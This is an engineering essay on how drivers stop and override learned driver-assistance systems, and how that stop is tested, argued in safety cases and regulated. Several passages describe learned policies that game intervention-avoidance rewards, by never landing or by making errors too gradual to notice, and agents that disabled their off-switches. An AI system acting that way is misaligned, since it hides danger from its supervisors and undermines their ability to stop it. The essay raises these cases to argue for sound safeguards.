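*DRARL* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines 2,843 takeovers from automated cars being tested in Beijing and Guangzhou, and reports that training on the raw data does not reliably improve a driving policy. Some drivers had intervened casually, and some mistakes had begun well before the takeover. The paper's method searches each recording for behaviour by other road users that was absent from the policy's training. If it finds none, it classifies the takeover as casual and discards it. This removes noise, but it would also discard a mistake the policy made in familiar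 traffic, which is surely worth learning from.

The absence of a takeover can be ambiguous too. Borg and colleagues point out, in discussing SMIRK, that a system can learn about a missed pedestrian from the driver's own braking but needs explicit feedback, such as a button press or a voice command, to learn about needless braking.

Until recently, outside researchers had little data for studying any of this. *TakeAD* (2025) attributes the scarcity of academic work to a lack of open takeover data, but *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) comes with a public dataset.

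*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant results for cars on sale, using 11,162 takeover recordings from production vehicles in three Chinese cities. In the raw logs, 35.8 per cent of the takeovers concerned navigation, such as a missed turn, so a takeover is often not a sign of danger.

The model plans six seconds ahead, and the simplest way to train it is to have it copy the path the car actually took. If a plan starts two seconds before the driver takes over, the recorded path contains two seconds of the model's mistake followed by four seconds of the driver's correction. A model that copies this path learns to make the mistake first and correct it late.

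Ren and colleagues therefore shifted the driver's correction earlier, by up to 2.5 seconds, and added variations of the model's own plans. A second network scored these candidates. They replaced the recorded path only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only if a candidate scored clearly higher. They then tested the versions on 587 difficult scenes reconstructed from real takeovers:

| Success rate | Original model | Copies the recorded paths | Learns from the refined paths |
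|---|---|---|---|
| All scenes | 70.87% | 75.30% | 81.60% |
| Another car cuts in | 86.94% | 84.90% | 92.65% |
| Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic | 40.82% | 38.78% | 51.02% |

Copying helped overall but made two categories slightly worse. The losses were about five scenes in one and a single scene in the other, so they could be chance. Still, a better average doesn't guarantee improvement in every kind of situation. The simulated traffic also followed its recorded paths whatever the car did, so the test couldn't show whether a new driving style provokes other drivers.

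Gao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about timing, using a simulator in which a rule-based program took the place of the human driver. When they added training labels for the last second before each takeover, the average time to collision rose from 7.53 to 7.99 seconds. They also found that the model performed best when takeover material made up 20 per cent of the training mix and worst when they trained it only on takeover material, presumably because it lost some of its ordinary driving skill.

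A manufacturer could also skip the corrections and only penalise takeovers. *RLIF* (2023) derives its reward from the expert's decision to intervene, so the program learns to avoid interventions. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) explain in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* that this approach is weak because an emergency stop signals that a behaviour should not continue, without indicating what to do instead. In their example, a supervisor stops a simulated lander whenever it descends too fast near the ground. The program trained only to avoid stops learned to stay away from the ground and never landed.

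A car trained this way might refuse to change lanes. Worse, it might learn to make errors that develop too gradually for the driver to notice, so that takeovers would become less frequent even as the danger increased. Pronovost and colleagues reduce the problem by also penalising departures from an earlier policy that can already do the task to some extent, though this helps only to the extent that the earlier policy is sound.

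No published study appears to show a production driving system that has learned to resist or avoid stops. The programs that disabled their switches did so in grid worlds where that was one of the available moves. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because hardly anyone seems to have looked for such behavior. The evaluations by Ren and colleagues and by Gao and colleagues measure outcomes such as collisions and completed routes, but neither reports what the retrained model does when a driver brakes or steers against it.

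### Keep the stop path out of training, and retest it after every update

Nobody can prove that a large driving model is safely interruptible, so the stop path should stay outside the learned model, behind a separate gate like openpilot's. The steering torque that counts as an override, the time-outs and the limits on steering and braking should be fixed values that training can't adjust. Hiding the brake signal from the model is no substitute, because a learner can still learn the effects of a button it cannot sense, as Riedl and Harrison note.

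A separate stop path can still become less useful when the model changes. Suppose an update shortens the following gap at 120 km/h from 2 seconds to 1.5, or from 67 metres to 50. The pedal switch, the gate and the time-outs work as before, but a driver who has to brake for the car ahead has half a second less to react. Drivers also have less time to react if a new model brakes later or steers harder into bends.

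The manufacturer should repeat the stop tests after every model update, however small. When Ren and colleagues retrained only the parts of their model that plan and select a path, the results changed in all five categories of scene.

Manufacturers should compare the old and new versions scene by scene, because a net loss of five scenes could mean that five got worse, or that thirty got worse and twenty-five improved. Any stop that worked before and fails now should hold up the release, even if the average has risen. Manufacturers also should not accept a lower takeover rate as proof of improvement without checking how close the remaining takeovers came to a collision.

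This rules out a version of SMIRK that Borg and colleagues sketched, in which each car would retrain its network every night. By morning, every car would have a slightly different, untested model. The cars can still upload their recordings overnight, as long as the new model isn't used on the road until it has passed the stop tests.

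## Test the stop and argue that it works

Retesting the stop after every update is worthwhile only if engineers can say what a pass shows. They explain this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They start with one claim, break it into smaller claims that together imply it, and attach evidence to each. An assessor can then challenge a weak step in the argument without reading thousands of pages of test reports.

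The claim for a stop mechanism is that the driver can end assistance at any time and remain in control. This is too vague to test. For a Level 2 car on a motorway, "at any time" could mean in every mode, during every manoeuvre and after any single fault. "In control" could mean that the car stays in its lane unless the driver steers it out, and that it doesn't hit anything the driver could have avoided in an ordinary car. The table breaks the claim down using these definitions and the time and distance budgets from the earlier examples.

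| Sub-claim | Pass criterion | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects the command | Every definite brake press, cancel press and steering override registers, even with one broken contact or one lost message | Code analysis, unit tests, broken switches on a bench |
| Output ends in time | Engine torque is gone within 210 milliseconds. Steering yields at once to a driver who steers, and otherwise fades over two seconds | Bench measurements of the slowest case, confirmed on a track |
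| The car stays controllable | An ordinary driver keeps the car within the 0.85 metres it has to spare on each side | Trials on a track or in a driving simulator |
| The driver knows | She can say immediately afterwards what the car is still doing | The same trials, with questions |

The engineers should also list their assumptions, for example that the brakes and power steering still work after the fault that made the driver want to stop. The two Ford recalls of 2025 show that this assumption can be false.

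After a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who wrote its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work as paperwork. A team that wants to launch a car faces the same temptation. One remedy is to write down in advance what result would disprove each sub-claim. For the sub-claim about detection, that could be a single definite press of the brake that is missing from the log.

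### From the code to the driver

The cheapest tests should come first, because they catch simple mistakes before anyone gets into a car.

In static analysis, a program checks source code without running it. The company comma.ai uses it on the code for the rules in openpilot's gate, the microcontroller that blocks the AI's commands when the driver brakes. According to its *opendbc* documentation, the analyser cppcheck looks for violations of MISRA C:2012, a set of rules for using the C programming language in critical systems. One of these rules bans requesting extra memory while the program runs, because such a request could fail just when the driver brakes. comma.ai also tests the analyser by inserting violations on purpose to see whether it reports them.

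Unit tests run small pieces of code with chosen inputs. comma.ai has unit tests for every supported car variant, and together these tests must execute every line of the safety code.

Tests can execute every line of code and still miss a bug. Suppose the gate should close if the driver is pressing the brake and either she wasn't pressing it a moment ago or the car is moving, but the programmer leaves out the check for movement. A test in which the driver starts to brake at 100 km/h executes the line and passes. But if the car is moving and she already has her foot on the brake when cruise control comes on, the gate stays open. Three conditions have only eight combinations, so the team can test all of them, which is a good reason to keep the gate small.

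comma.ai runs software tests on every commit, meaning every change a programmer submits, as *openpilot Documentation* explains. It has further tests that run on real hardware, and it keeps ten of its devices in a closet, where they continuously replay recorded drives. This catches regressions, which are things that worked before a change and no longer do.

UNECE classifies replay as open-loop testing because the recording doesn't respond to the software. Replay can reveal a crash or an altered command, but it can't show where the car goes after the driver brakes. Engineers need a closed-loop simulation to see that, because the simulated car responds to both the software and the driver.

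Simulation is good at finding the worst moment for a stop. If a lane change takes five seconds, cancelling it at every tenth of a second, at ten speeds and in ten bends, gives 5,000 runs, which a computer can finish overnight. A few may end with the car straddling the line, and the team should repeat those on a track.

On a hardware bench, engineers connect the real pedal switch, computers, wiring and steering motor to a simulated car. The bench is the best place to measure how quickly steering output ends after the pedal is pressed. The rig should press the pedal at random moments, because if the brake message goes out every 20 milliseconds and the rig always presses just beforehand, it will never measure the longest wait. The slowest result matters more than the average. A stop path that takes 150 milliseconds on average may take 600 milliseconds once in a thousand presses, when the bus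 is busy with other messages.

The next step is fault injection, in which engineers cause faults on purpose. They cut wires, freeze computers, repeat old messages and lower the supply voltage, then compare the response with the one the design predicts. They should time each fault for the worst moment. Cutting the data bus while the car was coasting would not have revealed the Fiat Chrysler defect, which required an active torque request.

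Testing the AI requires a different kind of fault injection, because a neural network that is wrong still sends its commands on time and in the correct format. Engineers can replace its output with the worst command that the limits allow, such as maximum steering towards the next lane, and then have a robot turn the wheel against it or press the brake. The stop fails the test if it works only when the network's commands are sensible. The test is easy to repeat after retraining, since it doesn't depend on what the new network has learned.

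A track test checks whether the whole car stops assisting when it is driven on real tyres and a real surface. Robots can press the pedal at the same point of a bend on every run, and check the force on the steering wheel against UNECE's limit of 50 newtons. A professional driver can do much the same, but she knows what is about to happen, so her results show how the car behaves but are little help in predicting what its owners will do.

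Trials with ordinary drivers fill that gap if the assistance stops without warning. Participants drive for long enough to relax, and then the assistance stops in a bend. The bend has a wide run-off area, and a safety driver has a second set of pedals. Only the first stop counts for each participant, because afterwards they expect another. Some participants should have their hands in their laps when the assistance stops, if the car allows it. The researchers measure how far the car drifts and then ask what the participant believes the car is doing.

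### What counting can prove

Suppose a stop fails with probability p each time. The chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident of an upper limit on p, the tester looks for the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This approximation is inaccurate when there are very few trials, so the table uses the exact formula.

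| Trials without a failure | The failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

Running 30,000 trials on a track at five minutes each would take 2,500 hours, or more than 300 working days. A bench that needs ten seconds per trial, running continuously, finishes in about three and a half days. One failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the tester would need about 47,000 trials to support the same claim.

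Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is poor for a brake pedal. If a million drivers each cancel the assistance ten times a week, 1,000 stops will fail every week. The usual target for the most demanding integrity level is fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Showing this by testing would take 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years on a single test rig.

The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use, which is harder to arrange than running many of them. A rig that presses the same pedal 30,000 times in the same warm room, with the same software and bus traffic, has mostly repeated one trial. Those presses provide some evidence about how the switch wears, but almost none about how the stop works on a cold morning or in a different production batch. Strictly, the count also restarts with each new software version, unless the manufacturer can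 argue that the change doesn't affect the stop path. Keeping the gate separate from the driving model makes that argument much easier.

Controllability trials commonly use twenty drivers. If all twenty keep the car in its lane, the tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence that at least 86 per cent of drivers would. Raising that figure to 90 per cent takes 29 drivers without a failure, and 99 per cent takes 299. ISO 26262 uses 90 and 99 per cent as the thresholds between its controllability ratings, so a manufacturer that claims the best of these ratings after testing twenty people is relying on engineering judgement for most of the claim. That may be reasonable for pressing a brake pedal, which drivers do every day, but it is much less reasonable for catching a steering wheel that has just gone slack.

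### Finding the faults that counting misses

Some failures occur only when two things happen together. Suppose the data bus fails once in a million hours of driving, and the stop fails only if cruise control is requesting torque at that moment, which it does a tenth of the time. Both happen together once in ten million hours. A manufacturer that drives test cars for 10,000 hours has a 0.1 per cent chance of seeing this failure, but an engineer can produce it in a minute by unplugging the bus while cruise control is requesting torque.

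Analysis helps the engineer decide what to unplug. In a fault tree, she starts with an unwanted result, such as "the brake press does not end speed control", and works backwards to everything that could cause it. If two routes carry the signal, both have to fail to cause that result. If each route fails on one trip in 10,000 and the failures are independent, both will fail on one trip in 100 million. But if 1 per cent of one route's failures come from a fuse it shares with the other, both will fail on one trip in a million, a hundred times as often. Testing a healthy car will almost never reveal the shared fuse, but anyone can find it by tracing the wiring diagram.

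Failure mode and effects analysis works in the other direction, from each part to the consequences of its failure. A team can also use it to estimate how many faults it has time to inject. A stop path with 20 parts, each of which can fail in three ways, has 60 single faults, 1,710 pairs of faults in different parts and 30,780 triples. At one minute per test, the single faults take an hour, the pairs a little over a day and the triples three weeks. Testing in several driving situations multiplies these times by the number of situations. A team can therefore realistically inject all the single faults and pairs in a few situations, and rely on analysis for the rest.

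Both methods depend on somebody thinking of the fault. This is a serious limitation, so the engineers who look for faults should include some who did not design the system.

### What authorities check under UN Regulation 171

An approval under Regulation 171 combines an audit, physical tests and monitoring after sale. The audit in Annex 3 comes closest to a review of a safety case. The manufacturer must explain its safety concept and analyse how the system behaves after any individual fault. It must also cover dangers that arise without a fault, for example when the system misinterprets its surroundings, as well as foreseeable misuse and cyber-attacks. The authority selects hazards and faults itself and checks whether the explanation is "understandable, logical", and whether the manufacturer has completed suitable validation plans. Overall risk must be no higher than with a manually driven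 vehicle in comparable situations.

For complex electronic systems, the authority's tests must include some in which the driver or another system overrides a declared function. The authority must also simulate a failure in at least one unit, but it must not check the response to several failures at once. UNECE therefore leaves all 1,710 pairs of failures in the example to the manufacturer. The tests can also miss a serious single fault. An authority that simulated only a camera failure would not have found a cruise control that locks when the data bus fails.

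Annex 4 specifies the physical tests, which the authority must carry out or witness. In one, the test car travels at 120 km/h while a target moving at 70 km/h cuts in from the next lane over a distance of 60 metres. The target must stay within 20 centimetres of its planned path. In another, the car takes a bend without any force on the steering wheel, first at 80 to 90 per cent of the maximum sideways acceleration the manufacturer has declared, and then at a speed that would require more than that maximum.

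An approval contains weaker evidence about ending the assistance than about the assistance itself, because the stop is tested much less precisely. The authority and the manufacturer agree on the test scenarios for overrides, failures and a driver who does not respond. They can run the override scenario on a track or a public road. Testers can measure against the 50-newton limit, but there is no comparable limit on how soon output must end. When the conditions for active mode are no longer met, for instance, output has to end in a "safe and timely manner". Many of the detailed tests do not allow the driver to correct the steering, because they are meant to show how well the system drives.

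The number of runs is small too. Each basic test takes two successful runs, and if one of the first two fails, the tester must repeat the test once. A system that succeeds with probability p passes with probability

p² + 2p²(1 − p) = p²(3 − 2p).

A system that fails three times in ten would pass 78 per cent of the time. To compensate, the manufacturer must supply evidence that the system shows each declared capability in at least 90 per cent of the corresponding tests, and the authority can demand more runs and vary the conditions. Ninety per cent is tolerable for a capability such as braking for a stationary car, because the driver can intervene if it fails, but it would be far too low for the stop, which the driver uses to intervene. UNECE does treat the two differently, since it requires the system to always provide a means to override or deactivate it.

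Learned software makes two runs even less informative, because a slightly different shadow can change what a neural network detects. According to GlobalAutoRegs, amendments drafted in May 2026 add a paragraph on test outcomes that do not repeat. A matching proposal for the first series of amendments refers to the repeatability of "non-rule-based" algorithms, and both went forward for a vote in November 2026. These changes are overdue, because such a system can pass a test one day and fail it the next without being changed.

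The authority must also check the system's driving on public roads in at least one country where the system will operate. The route should include places where the system nears its boundaries, such as tight bends or changes in visibility. UNECE excludes safety-critical and failure-related scenarios from these public-road checks.

Manufacturers may use simulation as evidence if they also submit an assessment of its credibility. Annex 5 lists five properties to examine: what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, how sound its data and algorithms are, what skill it takes to use, and whether it fits the purpose. The manufacturer should keep every version of the software that produced certification data, and be able to rerun a random simulation with an identical result. But most of the annex consists of recommendations, including one that assessors not substitute their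 own judgement for the manufacturer's on the expertise of the simulation team.

The simulated driver is the part of a stop simulation that most needs checking. Engineers can validate a tyre model on a track in an afternoon, but no measurement of the car will expose an error in the driver model. If the simulated driver always reacts after one second, almost any stop will look controllable.

Independent studies of controllability are valuable. According to a list of working papers on GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre presented the results of its vehicle studies to the group drafting the regulation in July 2025. Anyone who relies on controllability studies in a safety case should check how many drivers took part, where their hands were and whether they expected the event. Public evidence still seems limited. When the Chinese delegate asked about the safety of the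 regulation's earlier versions, the chair of the UN working party said the working party would welcome safety data from all delegations, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### The United States and China

American manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA does not approve a model before sale. No federal standard specifies how lane centring must yield to a driver. NHTSA can buy and test cars, open investigations and order recalls, but it usually sees the evidence about a stop only after somebody has reported a problem.

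The American system leaves no doubt about who is responsible, and a manufacturer can't excuse a defect by pointing to an official's two successful test runs. The threat of a recall also gives manufacturers a real incentive to prevent defects. But a recall comes too late for the first people who encounter the defect, and a stop's failures may go unreported for years if they are rare.

China's rules are becoming more detailed. Its first mandatory standard for combined driver assistance, GB 47955—2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* (2026) describes separate requirements for basic single-lane systems, basic multi-lane systems and systems that follow a navigation route, evaluated through track tests, road tests and a document review. The standard will affect many drivers, since about 70 per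 cent of new passenger cars sold in China in 2026 have combined assistance.

According to the ministry responsible, the Chinese standard has more detailed requirements than Regulation 171 on driver monitoring and on what users must be told (新京报, *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布*, 2026). It also adds track scenarios with set procedures and pass conditions.

| | UN Regulation 171 | United States | China, from 2027 |
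|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides before sale | An approval authority | The manufacturer | The government, through product admission |
| Main evidence | Audit, track and road tests | The manufacturer's own | Track and road tests, documents |
| Likely weakness for a stop | Scenarios open to negotiation | No outside check before sale | Designing for the listed scenarios |

Fixed scenarios are the better choice for testing the stop. They make results comparable between manufacturers and leave less to negotiation. Their drawback is that manufacturers know exactly what to prepare for, and a system tuned to pass a known track test may do worse just outside it. This matters less for the stop, because the test is meant to get manufacturers to tune their cars to release the steering within set limits on time and force.

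### When part of the system has learned its behaviour

Functional safety under ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken wire or a programming error. A neural network can cause harm without any fault if it misinterprets an unusual scene. ISO 21448, known as SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), covers this kind of hazard. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun or a worn lane marking, that expose a weakness in the design. They sort situations by whether they are known or unknown and safe or hazardous, and try to shrink both hazardous groups. The unknown hazardous group is harder to shrink because nobody can list the situations in it.

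Triggering conditions can make a stop fail as well. The sensor in the steering wheel may not register a gloved hand, and sunglasses may cause the monitoring camera to classify a sleeping driver as attentive. Nothing has broken in either case, so an engineer who tests only by injecting faults won't find these problems.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on safety for AI in road vehicles. It covers the specification and quality of training data, safety requirements for the learned part, and the argument that the learned part meets them. UL 4600, an American standard, is built around the safety case. It lists many points that the case must address. Manufacturers must also attach measurements to their claims, so that data from the road can disprove them. The standard is written for products that drive without human supervision. A Level 2 manufacturer can borrow its method but would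 have to add the driver, who is the hardest part to cover.

If the designers have kept machine learning out of the stop path, most of this applies only to the driver monitoring part of the stop argument. Driver monitoring usually relies on a neural network, and the manufacturer cites it as evidence that someone is ready to take over.

SMIRK, the simulated pedestrian brake with a neural network, has one of the few safety cases that anyone can read. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published it with the software. They followed AMLAS, a University of York method that builds the argument for a learned component in six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces documents that a reader can inspect. The method also keeps the final verification data separate from the development data, so that a network can't pass by memorising the test.

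The results show why a safety case needs several measures. The safety cage sharply cut false detections, but missed pedestrians rose fourteenfold. Reporting only the first figure would have made the cage look like a clear success. The team published both figures and judged them against limits it had set beforehand, which is more than most manufacturers show the public.

Under the counting rule, SMIRK's record of no failures in 25 simulated scenarios is compatible with a failure rate of up to 11 per cent. The real rate could be higher, because the rule assumes a random sample of real situations, whereas these scenarios were hand-picked and run in one simulator in ideal weather. The team limited its claim to such conditions, and the evidence for that claim is reasonable.

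The published safety case for SMIRK supports a claim about when the car brakes. It could not support a claim that the driver can stop the braking, because SMIRK has no control for this. The argument would fail at the step where the system must detect the driver's command. A thorough safety case can still omit a question that matters to drivers, so an assessor should read the top claim before evaluating the evidence.

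### What consumer ratings add

Consumer tests are useful because buyers can compare the published results. Euro NCAP's current protocol, *Assisted Driving* (2026), covers systems for motorways and for roads between towns. It rates how well the car assists drivers, keeps them involved and protects them when something goes wrong. It encourages manufacturers to check how the laboratory has set up their cars. This avoids unfair results, but manufacturers don't make the same check on an owner's three-year-old car with a dirty camera.

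In the United States, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, rates the safeguards around partial automation. It looks at how the car monitors the driver, how its warnings escalate, and what happens if the driver ignores them. In its first round, in March 2024, it rated 11 of 14 systems poor, two marginal, one acceptable and none good.

The IIHS also marks a system down if lane centring switches off whenever the driver adjusts the steering, because this discourages her from taking part. This penalty supports the earlier proposal to share steering gradually. Both organisations reward features that make a takeover more likely to go well, but neither rating shows that a driver who has been relaxing for an hour will keep the car in its lane when the steering support stops.

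### Where the evidence is usually weakest

A stop succeeds only if all four sub-claims hold, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that detection, timing and the driver's knowledge each hold 99.99 per cent of the time and controllability holds 90 per cent of the time. The stop then succeeds just under 90 per cent of the time, and making the brake switch ten times more reliable would barely change that. In practice, manufacturers tend to have their best evidence for the sub-claims that least limit the overall success rate.

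Detection of the command usually has the strongest evidence, because the code is short, the inputs are few and a test bench can run tens of thousands of trials in a week. The timing of the output is nearly as easy to test, although the manufacturer has to set its own limit and should explain that choice. Most of the remaining doubts about both concern shared parts and combinations of faults.

Evidence for controllability is much weaker. Every trial needs new people who do not expect the event, a few dozen participants is a large study, and researchers can rarely stage the most dangerous cases on a real road. Participants also know that they are in a study. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, an essay on supervising such systems, argues that it is unreasonable to expect people to react instantly to rare errors of a highly capable system unless there is a solid basis for believing that they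 are attentive and quick enough. A safe drive can turn into a fatal crash within seconds. If the essay is right, controllability may get worse as the driving model improves, because the driver has less reason to watch. A manufacturer's trial of last year's model would then overstate how safe this year's model is.

The claim that the driver knows what the car is doing probably has the weakest evidence of the sub-claims. Manufacturers can easily show that a symbol changed and a tone sounded, and an auditor can check both, but neither shows that the driver noticed and drew the right conclusion. In the small road studies described earlier, drivers often did not. This also affects the evidence for the first three sub-claims, because a driver who believes the car is still steering will not press the pedal, turn the wheel or do anything else those sub-claims cover.

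A manufacturer with money for one more test should therefore run it with ordinary drivers, and ask them what they think the car is doing before explaining it to them. Some should have owned the car for a year, because the habits that matter take months to form. Even then, a trial lasts an hour or two on a route the drivers didn't choose, so the safety case should state which of its claims the manufacturer will keep checking once the cars are on the road.

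## Check on the road what happens after a stop

Suppose a driver presses the cancel button while adaptive cruise control is braking behind a lorry. The system releases the brakes on time, and the display changes as it should. She then has to judge the gap, move her foot to the brake pedal and press hard enough. The lorry gets closer while she does this, so she may still hit it even though the stop worked.

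Tests before sale cover what happens after a stop poorly, because they involve few drivers, all of whom know they are in a study. Crash reports, recalls and recordings from ordinary roads can fill some of the gap.

### What 6,206 recorded takeovers looked like

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, published in November 2026, describes ADAS-TO, a dataset of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. Each takeover has a clip that runs from ten seconds before the system disengages to ten seconds after. The clip combines road video with signals from the pedals, steering and sensors that track the car ahead.

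Most takeovers are routine. In about 60 per cent of the clips, the driver was turning, changing lanes or stopping for a traffic light or sign. The researchers excluded these and the unclear cases, and analysed 6,206 takeovers in which the driver stayed in the lane or kept following another car. Sorting the clips involved some judgement. When team members relabelled 325 clips without seeing the first label, the two labels agreed in 79.4 per cent of cases.

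In 65.6 per cent of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver began to act while the system was still active. The median time between this action and disengagement was only 0.08 seconds, or 2.7 metres at 120 km/h, so many of these drivers were probably ending the assistance by braking or steering. The other drivers braked or steered at the moment of disengagement or later. Some had presumably pressed the cancel button first, while others were reacting to a system that had switched itself off, but the recordings don't reliably show which.

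For each takeover, the researchers then compared the lowest time to collision with the car ahead during the five seconds before disengagement and during the five seconds after. They also estimated how often the conflict was over within five seconds. They counted it as over when, for at least one second, the car was no longer closing on the one ahead or the time to collision was back to its earlier level.

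| Takeovers | Number | Lower minimum after disengagement | Conflict over within 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with valid measurements before and after | 3,827 | 62.5% | 81.9% |
| Still closing on the car ahead at disengagement | 2,031 | 78.5% | 75.5% |
| Still closing, same car ahead for the next 5 s | 994 | 78.4% | 78.0% |

In takeovers with braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. At 120 km/h, a car travels 40 metres in that time. Because the figure comes from an averaged curve, it is a poor guide to any one driver's reaction time. But it does mean that the moment of disengagement is too early to judge whether a takeover has gone well.

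Some takeovers were much closer to a crash than the averages suggest. The researchers picked out 749 clips with signs of danger, such as very hard braking or a very short time to collision. In 323 of them, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle in its path. The shortest time to collision after each of these takeovers had a median of 2.5 seconds, and in 40 per cent of them it was below two seconds. In 97 of the 323, the vehicle ahead was visible in the video but missing, late or wrong in the recorded signals. The recordings can't show whether a sensor or the software was to blame. The researchers selected the clips for being extreme, so these shares don't show how common such situations are.

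### Why this does not show that disengaging is dangerous

Drivers often take over because a gap is closing, and it tends to keep closing for a while whoever is braking, so the 78.5 per cent is not good evidence that drivers make things worse when they take over. The comparison also counts any further fall in the time to collision, however small. If the time to collision had been falling steadily until the takeover and fell for another tenth of a second, the takeover would count as having a lower minimum afterwards.

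The time to collision can even fall while the driver is braking hard enough. If s is the gap, c the closing speed and b the amount by which the car brakes harder than the vehicle ahead, the time to collision changes at a rate of

−1 + s × b / c².

It starts to rise only when b exceeds c²/s. To avoid a collision, the driver needs only half as much, c²/2s.

Suppose a car is doing 120 km/h, 60 metres behind a lorry doing a steady 80. The closing speed is 11.1 m/s and the time to collision is 5.4 seconds. Braking at just over 1 m/s² is enough to avoid the lorry, but the time to collision rises straight away only if the driver brakes at more than 2.1 m/s². If she brakes at 1.5 m/s², the time to collision falls to 5.0 seconds before it recovers, and the gap never drops below 19 metres. She would be among the study's 78.5 per cent.

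There is some evidence that the trouble starts before the takeover. The researchers fitted a simple rule for how hard drivers brake to 822 of the takeovers:

braking = 3.21 × v^0.74 × s^(−0.22) × c/s

Here v is the car's own speed in metres per second. The last factor, c/s, is called looming and measures how quickly the gap is closing relative to its size. For the car behind the lorry, the rule gives 3.2 m/s², so after a short delay a typical driver in the data would brake about three times as hard as she needs to.

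The researchers applied this rule to the period before disengagement, to see whether the assisted car was closing in faster than a human driver would have allowed. For every 0.01 per second of excess looming, the odds of a disengagement in the next quarter of a second were about 20 per cent higher. This fits the idea that drivers step in when the system brakes later than they would. But the effect is modest, since adding excess looming to a model that predicts disengagements raised its score only from 0.756 to 0.765, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The analysis covered 308 disengagements, 209 of which began with the brake pedal.

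Disengaging could still add some danger, for instance when a button press cancels braking that was already under way. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* acknowledges that the recordings can't show what would have happened if the system had stayed active. To find out part of the answer, a manufacturer could program half its cars to release the brakes over half a second and the other half over 1.5 seconds, then compare what happens after takeovers. Both versions would first have to pass the track tests and receive approval.

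The drivers in ADAS-TO are also an unusual group. The recordings come from the researchers' own drives around Tampa, Florida, and from volunteers in the openpilot community. Someone who installs an extra computer in a car and shares the recordings probably knows the limits of driver assistance better than the average owner, and may be more inclined to test them. Some people also contributed far more clips than others. The results aren't only about openpilot, because in about two-thirds of the clips the car's factory system was in control and openpilot only recorded.

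A bigger limitation is that every clip starts from a disengagement, so a driver who never noticed the stationary car ahead and never braked does not appear in the data.

### How long drivers need, and why the average misleads

Most research on takeovers uses driving simulators and studies takeovers that the car requests. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on Level 3 driving, in which drivers may read or watch a film until the car signals them to take over. It defines takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first conscious input. Researchers usually count a steering angle of more than two degrees, or a brake pedal pressed more than 10 per cent of the way, as that input.

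Takeover times vary widely. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies by Zhang and colleagues, the mean takeover time ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, depending on the study and condition, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) reported times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds when nothing was urgent. A car at 120 km/h travels 63 metres in the shorter of those two times and 857 metres in the longer.

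Circumstances explain part of the spread in takeover times. In one of the experiments that Liang and colleagues tabulate, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 in dense traffic. In another, where the drivers had been reading, the older group took 4.33 seconds and the younger group 3.61. Real cars can also give different results from simulators. Across 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, the average was only 1.14 seconds, though the drivers were presumably trained test drivers.

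An average is a poor design target because takeover times are skewed, with a few people taking very long. The older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times follow a log-normal distribution, a common shape for skewed data, a car that hands over control after 4.33 seconds would leave 42 per cent of them without enough time. One in twenty would need more than 7.8 seconds, and one in a hundred more than ten.

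Giving every driver 20 seconds to accommodate the slowest has a drawback. Liang and colleagues conclude that outcomes improve when drivers have more time than they need, but worsen when they have far too much. Drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. The review therefore proposes predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a buffer. This seems sensible as long as the system also checks whether the prediction was right. For lane centring, the simplest check is to keep steering until the driver is holding the wheel and looking at the road, however long that takes.

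These times don't transfer directly to Level 2. A Level 2 driver should already be watching the road, which ought to make her faster. But she often gets no takeover request, so she first has to notice that something is wrong, and times measured from a request leave out that delay. Manufacturers should therefore also measure from the moment the hazard became visible, which they can do with video like that in ADAS-TO.

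### Why drivers switch the assistance off

A log records that a driver pressed the brake, but not what she was thinking. For *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 Tesla users in North America about Autopilot and the beta version of Full Self-Driving, both Level 2 systems. They asked when the drivers turned off the assistance and when the car turned it off itself.

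Many drivers stepped in before anything had gone wrong, because they expected the system to fail in bad weather or on an unusual road. Others reacted to something it was doing, such as jerking the wheel, steering towards traffic in the next lane or creeping at junctions. Some took over for social reasons, because a passenger felt uneasy or because they were embarrassed about how the car's driving looked to people behind them. Others enjoyed driving or were trying out the limits of a new software version.

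The drivers also described unwanted stops. Sometimes the assistance ended for no reason they could identify, or because the car wrongly detected that they weren't paying attention. Some drivers stopped using the system for a while because of phantom braking, which is sudden hard braking without an obvious cause.

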